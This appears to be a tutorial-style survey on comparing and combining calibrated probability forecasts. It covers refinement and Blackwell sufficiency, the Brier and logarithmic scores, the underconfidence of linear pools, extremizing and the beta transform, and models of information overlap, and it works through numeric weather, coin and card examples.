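One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if and only if *S*(*t*) is at least as large at every threshold. Economists call this condition second-degree stochastic dominance and usually write it with integrals of the cumulative distribution of forecasts, which equal *S*(*t*). If forecasts must come from a finite list of probabilities, it is enough to check the thresholds on that list.

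The other test uses convex functions, whose graphs never bend downwards. One forecaster is at least as refined as another if and only if the average of *g*(*x*) over the forecasts is at least as high for every continuous convex function *g*. Blackwell's proof that the two tests agree uses the function that equals *t* − *x* below *t* and zero above it. This function is convex and its average is *S*(*t*), so a forecaster who passes the convex test also passes the threshold test. In the other direction, a straight line plus positive multiples of these bent lines can approximate any continuous convex function as closely as one likes. The straight line has the same average for both forecasters, because calibrated forecasts average to the base rate. The bent lines average at least as high for the forecaster who passes the threshold test, so *g* does too.

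A calibrated forecaster's resolution is the average of *x*², where *x* is the forecast, minus the square of the base rate. Because *x*² is convex, the more refined of two calibrated forecasters has at least as much resolution. The same is true under every proper scoring rule, because each has its own convex function. Bröcker showed that if one forecast is a function of another, it never has more resolution than the other, which is the special case with no noise.

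*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) develops a method of comparison that covers all proper scoring rules and all simple two-decision problems. A calibrated forecaster's Brier score, for example, is twice the average loss of users whose decision thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Given a forecast *x*, a user with threshold *t* picks the option with the smaller expected loss, either (1 − *x*)*t* or *x*(1 − *t*). Averaged over the thresholds, this loss is *x*(1 − *x*)/2, half of what a calibrated forecast of *x* contributes to the Brier score. Weighting the thresholds in proportion to 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which emphasizes those near 0 and 1, gives the logarithmic score instead.

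### The cost of a coarse forecast

The barometer in the previous section split B's 40 days at 60% into two groups of 20, with rain on 80% of the days in one and 40% in the other. Suppose the clouds also split the 60 days at 10% into 30 on which it never rains and 30 of which 6 are rainy. Forecaster E watches both the barometer and the clouds, and forecasts 0%, 20%, 40% or 80%. B's forecast is coarser than E's because B gives the same probability to days that E separates.

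| B says | E says | Days | Rainy days | Share of B's Brier score | Share of E's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 30 | 0 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 10% | 20% | 30 | 6 | 0.051 | 0.048 |
| 60% | 40% | 20 | 8 | 0.056 | 0.048 |
| 60% | 80% | 20 | 16 | 0.040 | 0.032 |
| All days | | 100 | 30 | 0.150 | 0.128 |

E's score is better than B's by 0.022, which equals the average variance of E's forecasts within B's groups. On the 60% of days when B forecasts 10%, E forecasts 0% or 20%, each 0.1 away, so the variance is 0.01 and contributes 0.006. On the 40% of days when B forecasts 60%, E forecasts 40% or 80%, each 0.2 away, so the variance is 0.04 and contributes 0.016.

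Foster and Hart prove that dividing groups more finely never worsens the refinement score under any proper scoring rule. For the Brier score, this is because *x*(1 − *x*) is concave, so its value at an average is at least the average of its values. The loss from merging groups grows with the square of the distance between their probabilities, so rounding does little harm. A calibrated forecaster who rounds every forecast to the nearest 10% moves each one by at most 0.05 and worsens the expected Brier score by at most 0.0025.

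B's coarseness hurts only people whose thresholds lie between 0% and 20% or between 40% and 80%. Someone who carries an umbrella when the forecast is above 25% does the same thing every day whether they follow B or E.

### Forecasters whom refinement cannot rank

The ordering is only partial, so it does not rank some pairs of forecasters. F forecasts a 0% chance of rain on 40 days, and it rains on none of them. F forecasts 50% on the other 60 days, and it rains on 30 of them. F is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, the same as B's.

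The table gives the total losses of three users over the 100 days. For the user with a 5% threshold, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1 unit and getting soaked is a loss of 19. The corresponding losses are 1 and 3, as before, for the user with a 25% threshold, and 11 and 9 for the user with a 55% threshold. Units differ between users, so losses can be compared only within a column.

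| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Brier score | Loss, 5% user | Loss, 25% user | Loss, 55% user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0.21 | 70 | 70 | 270 |
| D | 20%, 60% | 0.18 | 70 | 55 | 245 |
| B | 10%, 60% | 0.15 | 70 | 34 | 230 |
| E | 0%, 20%, 40%, 80% | 0.128 | 40 | 34 | 170 |
| F | 0%, 50% | 0.15 | 30 | 30 | 270 |

From A down to E, each forecaster is more refined than the one before, and no user's loss rises. F does not fit this pattern. The 5% user loses 70 units with B, whose forecasts are never low enough for that user to leave the umbrella at home, and only 30 with F. The 55% user loses 230 with B and 270 with F, whose forecasts are never high enough for that user to carry one. Computing *S*(*t*) for both forecasters shows that users with thresholds below 30% do better with F, users between 30% and 60% do better with B, and users above 60% never carry an umbrella and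 do equally well with either. Over evenly spread thresholds, these advantages cancel exactly, which is why the Brier scores are equal. The logarithmic score gives more weight to users near 0 and 1, and it favours F, with 0.416 against 0.464 for B.

E's Brier score is better than F's by 0.022, but the users at 5% and 25% both do better with F. Only a ranking by refinement guarantees that no user would do better with the lower-ranked expert. DeGroot accepts that such a strong comparison leaves some pairs of experts unranked, and suggests using a strictly proper scoring rule to extend it to a ranking of all calibrated experts. The extension never contradicts the refinement ordering, but different rules can rank the unranked pairs differently.

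### The gain from a second report

DeGroot defined an expert as someone whose probability the listener would adopt without change, and pointed out that this definition causes a problem when there are two experts. A listener who has adopted one expert's 60% has no reason to simply replace it with the other's 40%. The best use of both reports is to find the probability of the event given both. In a long record, this is how often the event happened when the two forecasters gave those two numbers. Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, calls a combination efficient if it uses all the information in the reports, as this probability does.

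The Brier gain has a simple formula. Let *p* be one forecaster's report and let *r* be the frequency of the event among occasions with the same pair of reports. Grouping the occasions by pair of reports keeps *p* constant within each group, so Sanders's split still holds, with *r* in place of *f*. Its first part becomes the average of (*p* − *r*)², and its second is the score of someone who states *r* each time. Therefore

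Brier score of *p* − Brier score of *r* = average of (*p* − *r*)²

If the forecaster is calibrated, recalibration would have gained nothing, so the whole improvement comes from information in the other report. The gain is zero only if *r* equals *p* for every pair of reports that occurs. This is DeGroot and Fienberg's condition for one forecaster to be sufficient for the pair, meaning that once the listener has heard that forecaster, the other's report never changes the probability. Foster and Hart prove the corresponding identity for every proper rule, with the previous section's extra penalty *d*(*p*, *r*) in place of the squared difference. Whether a second report adds anything therefore doesn't depend on which strictly proper rule is used, although which forecaster ranks higher can.

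B is more refined than D, but the condition on the pair is much more demanding than that. If D's forecasts were B's with noise added, they would give no new information to someone who already had B's. However, D's record, taken alone, is equally consistent with D having independent knowledge. The table shows two ways the same 100 days could unfold. In both, B has 6 rainy days at 10% and 24 at 60%, and D has 15 rainy days at each forecast.

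| B says | D says | Rainy days if D is a noisy copy of B | Rainy days if D has other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 6 of 60 | 1 of 50 |
| 10% | 60% | no such days | 5 of 10 |
| 60% | 20% | 9 of 15 | 14 of 25 |
| 60% | 60% | 15 of 25 | 10 of 15 |

With the noisy copy, the frequency always equals B's forecast and the best combined score is 0.15. With the other information, the frequencies are 2%, 50%, 56% and 67%, and the best combined score is 0.130. Most of the 0.020 gain comes from the 10 days when D forecasts 60% and B forecasts 10%. A listener who already hears B would therefore learn more from D than from another forecaster who always agrees with B, even though D is less refined.

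Blackwell found a condition that rules out such reversals. If one experiment is sufficient for another, and a third is independent of both given the state, then the first and third together are sufficient for the second and third together. Without that independence, ranking experts by refinement is a poor guide to whom to consult second.

When two calibrated forecasters disagree, at least one could improve by taking account of the other's forecast. If one says 20% on some days when the other says 40%, the frequency of rain on those days cannot equal both numbers. Two calibrated forecasters also cannot disagree so consistently that one says 20% exactly when the other says 40%, because calibration would require rain on both 20% and 40% of those days. Economists know this as a case of Robert Aumann's agreement theorem.

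Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*, give a general limit on which forecasts two calibrated experts can make together. Let A be any set of forecasts for the first expert and B any set for the second. The number of rainy days when the first forecast is in A, minus the number of rainy days when the second is in B, cannot exceed the number of all days when the first is in A and the second is outside B. Simple counting shows that calibrated experts must satisfy this inequality. Conversely, if a pattern of reports satisfies it for every choice of A and B, some arrangement of information could produce that pattern with both experts calibrated. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020), in *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, show that the inequalities are a quantitative version of the agreement theorem, and they calculate how strongly two experts' forecasts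 can move in opposite directions. For an event with a base rate of 50%, the covariance of the reports is never below −1/32. A listener who sees a lower value over a long series can conclude that at least one expert is not calibrated, without waiting for any outcomes.

### DeGroot's two experts

Within these limits, two modestly informed forecasters can still together know every outcome. In DeGroot's example, two calibrated experts forecast only 25% or 75%. Their forecasts and the outcomes on 16 typical occasions are as follows.

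| One expert says | The other says | Occasions | Does the event happen? | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 1 | always | 25% |
| 25% | 75% | 3 | never | 50% |
| 75% | 25% | 3 | never | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 9 | always | 75% |

Each of two experts says 25% on 4 occasions, 1 of which has the event, and 75% on 12 occasions, 9 of which have it, so both are calibrated. The event happens exactly when they agree, so a listener who hears both knows the outcome for certain.

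A card game produces these numbers. Two people each draw a card from separate packs that are three-quarters red, and the event is that the colours match. Someone who sees a red card gives the match a probability of 75%, and someone who sees a black card gives it 25%. Each person knows only one of the two colours that decide the outcome, and one colour alone is not very informative.

Each expert's Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, whichever number the expert states. The average of the two reports scores

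(1 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.5² + 9 × 0.25²) / 16 = 0.164

and the best use of the pair scores 0. The identity for the gain gives the same result. The combined probability is always 0 or 1, which is 0.25 away from the expert's report on 12 occasions and 0.75 away on 4, and the average of the squares is (12 × 0.0625 + 4 × 0.5625)/16 = 0.1875.

Averaging recovers only an eighth of the possible gain, but the average still contains all the information. It takes three values, and the event always happens when the average is 25% or 75% and never when it is 50%. Recalibrating the average from a long record would therefore give a score of 0. The recalibration has to turn a report of 25% from both experts into 100%. No rule that raises the combined probability whenever both reports rise can do this.

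The possibility this example illustrates is general, though the example looks contrived. Dawid and colleagues prove that whenever two calibrated experts' reports are spread smoothly over a range of values, without concentrating on particular pairs of numbers, it is logically possible that the two reports together determine the outcome. Suppose two experts' reports are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The only consistent rule is then that the event happens when the reports add up to more than 100%. Each expert is calibrated under that rule, because when one reports *x*, the other's report exceeds 1 − *x* with probability *x*. Each scores 0.167 alone, their average scores 0.125, and a forecast using both reports scores 0. The correction is less strange here, since the event happens exactly when the average is above 50%. Moving the average all the way to the nearer extreme, which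 is the limiting case of extremizing, is therefore always right.

### Two reports of 2/3

These examples assume that the listener knows how often the event follows each pair of reports. With a single pair of reports and no record, it can be impossible to determine the best way to combine them. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it, and two people who have both seen heads each report the probability that the coin is two-headed. A two-headed coin always gives heads and a fair coin gives heads half the time, so each correctly reports 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

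If both people saw the same flip, the second report adds no information, and the combined probability is 2/3. If each saw a separate flip of the same coin, the coin has landed heads twice, which a fair coin does only a quarter of the time, and the combined probability is 1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5. The reports are identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from them which probability is right.

| | Each person alone | Best use of both reports | Combining with the wrong assumption |
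|---|---|---|---|
| Both see the same flip | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.180 |
| Each sees a separate flip | 0.167 | 0.100 | 0.111 |

The scores in the table come from repeating the game many times. Someone who sees tails reports 0%, and a listener who hears one report of 0% knows that the coin is fair. Much of the gain from separate flips comes from this. The last column is for a listener who responds to two reports of 2/3 with 4/5 when the flip was shared, or with 2/3 when there were two flips. Here, counting the same evidence twice worsened the score about as much as overlooking separate evidence.

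A record of the two people's reports would soon reveal the answer. With a shared flip they never disagree, but with separate flips, a quarter of the time, one says 2/3 and the other says 0%. In a second example from Satopää and colleagues, a record of reports does not help. In weather terms, one forecaster knows only whether the wind blows from the sea or the land, and the other knows only whether the pressure is falling. The four combinations of wind and pressure are equally common. Here are two climates that would lead to the same reports.

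| Wind | Pressure | Wind forecaster says | Pressure forecaster says | Chance of rain, first climate | Chance of rain, second climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | Falling | 60% | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Sea | Steady | 60% | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| Land | Falling | 40% | 60% | 80% | 20% |
| Land | Steady | 40% | 40% | 0% | 60% |

In both climates it rains on 60% of days with a sea wind, 40% of days with a land wind, 60% of days with falling pressure and 40% of days with steady pressure. Both forecasters are calibrated, and each pair of reports occurs as often in one climate as in the other. But when both forecasters report 60%, the chance of rain is 40% in one climate and 100% in the other. Someone combining the reports could tell the climates apart only from a record of whether it rained after each pair.

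The right way to combine two agreeing forecasts depends on the base rate, so intuition can mislead when the base rate is unknown. Satopää imagines two doctors who each give a patient a 90% chance of being healthy, one after seeing only a scan and the other after seeing only a blood test, and argues that anyone who saw both results would be more than 90% confident. That is right if both results raised the doctors' confidence. Suppose the test results are independent among healthy people and among sick people. Then, by a formula in Dawid and colleagues, the combined odds are the product of the two doctors' odds, divided by the odds at the base rate. A 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1. If half of such patients are healthy, the combined odds are 81 to 1, or 99%. If 90% are healthy, neither result has changed the probability, and the combined probability is also 90%. If 95% are healthy, the odds at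 the base rate are 19 to 1, and the combined probability falls to 81%, because each result alone lowered the probability from 95% to 90%.

### What forecasters know and what their reports reveal

Forecasters' reports may not reveal everything they know, so even the best combination of the reports may fall short of a forecast based on all their information. Satopää and colleagues therefore distinguish two standards for a combined forecast. The "oracular" one is the probability given all the information the forecasters used, and the "revealed" one is the probability given only the numbers they reported. The two coincide in the coin game, because a report of 2/3 can only mean heads and a report of 0% can only mean tails. They also coincide in DeGroot's example, because each report reveals the colour of a card.

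The revealed and oracular forecasts differ when different observations lead to the same number. If the packs in the card game are changed so that half the cards are red, someone who sees a card of either colour gives a match a probability of 50%, so both experts always say 50%. Their reports then give no information about the outcome, and the best Brier score anyone can get from them is 0.25. If the two experts showed each other their cards, they would know the outcome and score 0. The identity for the gain applies again, with all the forecasters' information in place of the second report. Hearing only the numbers raises the average Brier score by the average squared difference between the revealed and oracular forecasts, which in this game is the entire 0.25.

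Forecasters may also leave some of what they know out of their forecasts. Satopää and colleagues mention someone who predicts elections from the economy and ignores everything else they have read. The oracular standard counts only the information forecasters used, so even it can fall short of what they could have achieved by using everything available to them.

Experts' reports may leave out some of their evidence. Dawid and colleagues think that ideally every expert would give the listener all their data and background knowledge to combine, but that this is almost always impossible. The listener usually has only the reported forecasts, because there may be too much data to share, companies may keep it confidential, and experts often cannot say clearly what their intuitive opinions are based on.

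To use the numbers well, a listener needs a record of past forecasts and outcomes, and the necessary record grows very quickly with the number of forecasters. Two forecasters who use multiples of 10% can produce 121 pairs of reports, and five can produce 161,051 combinations. In a record of a few hundred occasions, most of these combinations never appear, and many of the others appear only once. Someone combining several people's forecasts therefore usually has to assume how much their information overlaps, and the quality of the combined forecast depends on how accurate that assumption is.

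## Theory and simulation of averaging calibrated forecasts

People who do not know how much several forecasters' information overlaps usually average the probabilities. Statisticians call a weighted average of probabilities a linear pool. In *Combining probability forecasts*, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved that if calibrated forecasters sometimes disagree, their average is uncalibrated and, over the whole record, too close to the base rate. The result holds for any number of forecasters and any fixed positive weights. Dawid and colleagues had proved a version of it for two experts in 1995. Recalibrating the average improves its score under every strictly proper rule.

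*Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) illustrates the effect with a small example. Two experts forecast the chance of rain on each of 90 days, and their forecasts are always 1/3 or 2/3.

| Days | Expert 1 says | Expert 2 says | Average | Rainy days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 20 of 30 |
| 31–60 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 of 30 |
| 61–90 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 20 of 30 |

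Both experts are calibrated. Each forecasts a 1/3 chance of rain on 60 days, and it rains on 20 of them. Each forecasts a 2/3 chance on the other 30 days, and it rains on 20 of those. The base rate is 40 days in 90, or 44%. When the average of their forecasts is 50%, it rains 67% of the time, and when the average is 33%, it never rains, so both averages are too close to the base rate.

### The proof

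Here *m* is the average forecast, and the forecasters' disagreement on each occasion is the weighted average of (*p* − *m*)² across them. The proof compares the Brier score of *m* with the score it would have if it were calibrated.

When a calibrated forecaster says *p*, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *p*). If *m* were calibrated, its Brier score would therefore equal the average of *m*(1 − *m*).

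Its actual score follows from two facts about squares. Whatever the outcome *y*, the weighted average of (*p* − *y*)² equals (*m* − *y*)² plus the disagreement. Therefore

Brier score of *m* = average of the members' Brier scores − disagreement

The members are calibrated, so their scores average out to the average of *p*(1 − *p*). The weighted average of *p*² is *m*² plus the disagreement, so the weighted average of *p*(1 − *p*) is *m*(1 − *m*) minus the disagreement. Putting the two together,

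Brier score of *m* = average of *m*(1 − *m*) − 2 × disagreement

Disagreement is positive whenever forecasters with positive weight sometimes differ, so the average *m* then scores better than its own probabilities imply. A calibrated forecast cannot do that, so *m* is uncalibrated, specifically underconfident. In the example, the experts differ on two days in three, and on those days each is 1/6 from the average, so the disagreement is 1/54, or 0.0185. The average's probabilities imply a Brier score of 0.241, but its actual score is 0.204.

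The same equation explains why the average *m* is too close to the base rate. A calibrated forecast's Brier score is the uncertainty term minus the variance of the forecast. Recalibrating *m* lowers its score further, so the recalibrated forecast's variance must exceed that of *m* by more than twice the disagreement. The claim about other scoring rules also follows, because every strictly proper rule has a reliability term that is positive for an uncalibrated forecast and that recalibration removes.

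### Away from the base rate, not away from one half

Moving a pooled probability outwards is called extremizing. The simplest version multiplies the average's distance from the base rate by a constant. Satopää and Ungar (2015) propose a linear correction of this kind for forecasts of any real-valued quantity. Fitting a straight line to outcomes and averages gives the best constant:

Factor = 1 + disagreement / variance of the average

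For Guo and colleagues' experts, the variance of the average is 1/162, so the factor is 1 + 3 = 4. An average of 50% is 5.6 points above the base rate, and an average of 33% is 11.1 points below it. Multiplying these distances by four gives forecasts of 67% and 0%, which are both exactly right.

Researchers have often described extremizing as pushing probabilities away from one half, which would have left the 50% unchanged. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, ask when extremizing is appropriate and when a pool should instead be made less extreme. The published version, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, recommends defining the shift relative to the base rate. The choice of reference point matters most for rare or very common events. The two doctors who each gave a patient a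 90% chance of being healthy, when 95% of such patients are, should together arrive at 81%, which is farther from the base rate but closer to one half.

The theorem concerns the record as a whole, so a particular value of the average may need a correction in the other direction. In DeGroot's card game, two reports of 25% mean that the event is certain, although the base rate is 62.5%. The straight-line rule can also give probabilities above 100%. If two forecasters' reports are independent and equally weighted, the variance of their average equals their disagreement, so the rule doubles the average's distance from the base rate. With a base rate of 50%, two reports of 80% would then give 110%.

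### Why the average can still beat every member

The average of differing forecasts always has a lower squared-error penalty than those forecasts have on average, and the gap is the same whether or not the event happens. Suppose two forecasters give rain a 20% and a 60% chance. If it rains, their penalties are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, while the pooled forecast of 40% has a penalty of 0.36. If it stays dry, their penalties are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20, while the pooled forecast has a penalty of 0.16. The gain is 0.04 in both cases, which is the squared distance of each forecast from 40%.

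The average also beats the best member only when the disagreement exceeds the gap between the best member's score and the members' average score. Forecasters B and D from the previous section have Brier scores of 0.15 and 0.18, so the gap is 0.015. If D's forecasts are B's with noise added, the disagreement is 0.0075 and the equal average scores 0.1575, which is worse than B alone. If D has other information, the disagreement is 0.0175 and the average scores 0.1475, slightly better than B.

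Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, extends these results beyond yes-or-no events to kernel scores, a family of proper scoring rules built from a measure of distance between outcomes. The family includes the Brier score and the continuous ranked probability score, which scores a forecast of a whole distribution, such as the range of temperatures possible tomorrow. For every kernel score, the linear pool beats its members' average score by exactly their disagreement, whatever the outcome, and the pool is underconfident by exactly twice the expected disagreement. The underconfidence result requires only that each member scores, on average, as well as its own forecasts imply, which is a weaker condition than calibration.

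Krüger's work also bears on the choice of weights. When all members are equally good, the best fixed weights are those that maximize disagreement, and these are equal weights if every pair of members disagrees equally on average. The logarithmic score is not in the family because it penalizes stating *p* when *q* is right differently from stating *q* when *p* is right.

Forecasters of continuous quantities can instead average quantiles. For temperature, they might average each forecaster's 10% quantile, the value that the forecaster thinks the temperature has a 10% chance of falling below. This average is usually sharper than the linear pool, but Krüger proves that under mild conditions it isn't calibrated either.

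### Ranjan and Gneiting's simulation

How much of the loss from averaging is miscalibration, and how much is lost information? Ranjan and Gneiting simulated a case in which the best possible forecast is known. Each occasion has two independent quantities, *x*₁ and *x*₂, drawn from normal distributions centred on zero with variances *V*₁ and *V*₂. The event happens with probability Φ(*x*₁ + *x*₂), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. One forecaster sees only *x*₁ and the other only *x*₂, and each correctly works out the probability from what they see:

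*p*₁ = Φ(*x*₁ / √(1 + *V*₂)) and *p*₂ = Φ(*x*₂ / √(1 + *V*₁))

The square roots allow for the quantity the forecaster cannot see. The uncertainty term is 0.25 for every forecast in the table.

| Forecast | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*₁ | 0.2113 | 0.0003 | 0.0389 |
| *p*₂ | 0.1685 | 0.0002 | 0.0816 |
| Equal average | 0.1590 | 0.0382 | 0.1291 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 0.1199 | 0.0004 | 0.1305 |
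| Best possible, Φ(*x*₁ + *x*₂) | 0.1186 | 0.0004 | 0.1318 |

The members' scores average 0.1899, so their disagreement must be 0.0309, which is enough for the equal average to beat the better member. The average still scores 0.0404 worse than the best possible forecast. Of that shortfall, 0.0027 is missing resolution and 0.0378 is miscalibration, so the average separates the occasions almost as well as possible but assigns them the wrong probabilities.

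Suppose both forecasters report 70%, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ have variances of 1 and 2, which give expected scores within 0.004 of those in the table. Since Φ⁻¹(0.7) is 0.524, the first forecaster has seen *x*₁ = 0.524 × √3 = 0.908 and the second *x*₂ = 0.524 × √2 = 0.742. These sum to 1.65, so the probability given both observations is Φ(1.65) = 95%. The average of the two reports is 70%, which is 25 percentage points too low.

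An average of 70% can also come from reports of 50% and 90%. The best forecast is then 96.5% or 99%, depending on which forecaster says 90%. Since the best forecast is similar in all these cases, a listener who hears only the average and knows how to recalibrate it loses little.

### The beta transform

Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to pass the linear pool through a flexible curve. The curve is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, α and β:

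*H*(*m*) = (integral from 0 to *m* of *t*^(α−1) (1 − *t*)^(β−1) d*t*) / (the same integral from 0 to 1)

The beta cumulative distribution function rises from 0 to 1, so no pooled probability can leave that range. When both parameters are 1, it leaves the average forecast *m* unchanged. When both are 3, it turns 60% into 68% and 70% into 84%. When both are 9, it gives 80% and 96%, roughly the values needed in the simulated setting. Equal parameters leave 50% in place, and unequal ones move the fixed point, which helps when the base rate is far from one half. Parameters below 1 pull probabilities towards the middle, which can correct for overconfident members. With both at 0.5, 70% becomes 63%.

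The parameters and the weights of the average must come from past forecasts and outcomes. In the simulation, the transformed pool came within 0.0013 of the best possible score. Its resolution was slightly higher than the equal average's, probably because the fitted weights can favour the better-informed forecaster. Ranjan and Gneiting also tested the method on real rain forecasts, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extended both the theorem and the transform to forecasts of continuous quantities. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) still uses the method as an example of a non-linear pool.

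### Medians and other kinds of average

The theorem covers only weights fixed in advance, so it does not apply to the median or to an average that drops the highest and lowest reports. Satopää proved that these fail too. Satopää's result covers any rule that returns the common forecast when everyone agrees and otherwise a number strictly between the lowest and highest reports, including the geometric mean and the average of log odds. If calibrated forecasters have finite information and sometimes disagree, no such rule makes the best use of their reports.

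On some days the best combined probability reaches its highest value, say 80%. A calibrated forecaster's report is the average of the best combined probabilities over all the days with that report, so no forecaster ever reports more than 80%. If the forecasters disagreed on one of these days, any number strictly between their reports would be below 80% and therefore wrong. A rule that always picks such a number when forecasters disagree can be right only if they all report 80% on exactly these days. The same argument then applies to the remaining days, starting with the next highest value, until it shows that the forecasters must agree every day.

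The word "strictly" matters, as one of Satopää's examples shows. Two people predict whether a fair die will show an even number. One can see only whether it shows a 1, and says 0% if it does and 60% otherwise. The other can see only whether it shows a 6, and says 100% if it does and 40% otherwise. When the die shows 2, 3, 4 or 5, the reports are 60% and 40%, and the right combined probability is their average, 50%. When it shows a 1, the reports are 0% and 40%, and the right combined probability is 0%, the same as the lower report. The right combined probability never leaves the range of the reports, but the plain average is wrong when the die shows a 1 or a 6, which is a third of the rolls.

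### How overlap determines the right correction

Satopää and colleagues, whose two-coin example showed that identical reports can call for different combined probabilities, built a model in which a single number describes the overlap between forecasters' information. The model treats all the information relevant to an event as a great many small pieces, each counting for or against it, and the event happens if their total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces and states the correct probability given that sum. The sums follow normal distributions, hence the name Gaussian partial-information model. In the model, δ is the share of the information that each forecaster uses, λ is the share of one forecaster's information that another also uses, and the base rate is 50%. Ranjan and Gneiting's simulation is a special case without overlap, and with variances of 1 and 2 its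 forecasters hold 25% and 50% of the information.

If a forecaster holds a share δ of the information and the pieces they have seen sum to *X*, the unseen pieces have variance 1 − δ, so the forecaster reports *p* = Φ(*X*/√(1 − δ)). A forecaster who holds 30% of the information and reports a probability of 70% has therefore seen *X* = 0.524 × √0.7 = 0.439. If two such forecasters have no information in common, their sums add up to 0.877 and the unseen pieces have variance 0.4, so the combined probability is Φ(0.877/√0.4) = Φ(1.39), or about 92%. If they have used exactly the same information, the combined probability stays at 70%.

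For *N* equally informed forecasters, the best use of their reports is to average the values of Φ⁻¹(*p*), multiply by

*g*√(1 − δ) / √(1 − *g*δ), where *g* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)λ)

and convert the result back into a probability with Φ. The table applies this to two forecasters who both say 70%.

| Share of the information each holds | No overlap | 25% overlap | 50% overlap | 75% overlap | Full overlap |
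|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 81% | 76% | 73% | 70% |
| 30% | 92% | 83% | 77% | 73% | 70% |
| 50% | 100% | 91% | 80% | 74% | 70% |

The correction shrinks quickly as the overlap in forecasters' information grows. The quantity *g* works like an effective number of independent forecasters. It is 2 for two people with no overlap, and it never exceeds 2 for people who share half their information, however many there are. If a large crowd of such people each held 30% of the information and forecast 70%, their combined forecast should be 92%, the same as for two people with no overlap who each held 30% and forecast 70%.

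Partial overlap also creates a problem that no weighting of the reports solves. Suppose that each of two forecasts equals the base rate plus a private part and a shared part. Satopää shows that their average counts the shared part in full and each private part by half. Adding the two forecasts' departures from the base rate counts the private parts in full but the shared part twice. Someone who sees only the two forecasts cannot separate the parts, so the best linear rule overcounts the shared part to undercount the private parts less. With equally informed forecasters and 50% overlap, it gives the shared part a weight of 4/3 and each private part 2/3.

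Satopää and colleagues therefore suggest averaging the forecasts of people who work closely together and extremizing more when people draw on separate sources. Listeners can also estimate δ and λ from the reports on a single event, without any past outcomes, because better-informed forecasters tend to give probabilities farther from 50% and forecasters with the same information tend to agree.

### If forecasters see the same thing with noise

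An older tradition, the measurement-error view, attributes disagreement between forecasters to error. It assumes that an event has a true probability and that each forecaster perceives it, or some function of it such as the log odds, with a random error that averages zero. Disagreement then reflects no private information. Averaging the reports cancels the errors, and extremizing the average would make it worse. The standard illustration is the 1906 country fair where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Satopää points out that they were all looking at the same ox. Their average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

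Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem doesn't contradict this, because forecasts with such errors aren't calibrated. They are overconfident because part of their distance from the base rate is noise, and averaging pulls them back toward the base rate. For continuous quantities, Gneiting and Ranjan similarly explain that linear pooling tends to widen distributions, which helps when the members' distributions are too narrow.

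One formula covers both views. Suppose each report is a calibrated forecast plus independent noise. Let *I* be the variance of the calibrated forecasts, λ the correlation between any two of them, and *s* the variance of the noise. The best factor by which to multiply the average's distance from the base rate is

*N* × *I* / (*I* + *s* + (*N* − 1)λ*I*)

Without noise this is the *g* of the Gaussian model, which is at least 1. If the forecasters all have the same information (λ = 1), it is *I*/(*I* + *s*/*N*), which is below 1 and approaches 1 as the crowd grows. Plain averaging is exactly right when *s* = (*N* − 1)(1 − λ)*I*. For two forecasters, this means that the noise in a report has the same variance as the forecaster's private information. For ten, the variance of the noise would have to be nine times that of the private information. Under these assumptions, the plain average of a bigger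 crowd is more likely to need extremizing.

Noise can itself be a reason to extremize, because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. If everyone believes 95% but errs by 10 points in either direction, half will say 85% and the rest can say at most 100%, so the average is at most 92.5%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* identifies this effect as one cause of averages that are too close to 50%, and notes that the median avoids it. The other cause, described above, is that each person lacks information that others have.

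Satopää and colleagues object to the measurement-error view. It requires a true probability for each event, and it implies that all the forecasters are trying to apply the same procedure to the same data and making many small mistakes, which is hard to believe of people predicting wars or elections. Satopää also proves that when forecasters have different information, adding more noisy forecasts makes the errors vanish, but the average approaches a typical forecast, not the forecast of someone who knows everything they collectively know.

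The partial-information model has the opposite weakness of treating every difference between reports as information, so it extremizes noise as well. Real forecasts presumably contain both information and noise. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, apply a model with separate terms for bias, information and noise to a wide range of pooling methods.

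### When extremizing hurts

Extremizing will sometimes be a mistake even if the forecasters are calibrated and the Gaussian model is correct. Suppose two forecasters each hold 30% of the information and share half of what they know. Under the distribution that Satopää and colleagues derive, someone who had seen everything the two had seen would give a probability more extreme than their average (taken on the Φ⁻¹ scale), on the same side of 50%, in about 74% of cases. The probability would be on the same side but less extreme in 15% of cases, and on the other side of 50% in the remaining 11%. They also show that extremizing the average slightly is more likely to help than to harm, unless all the forecasters have the same information.

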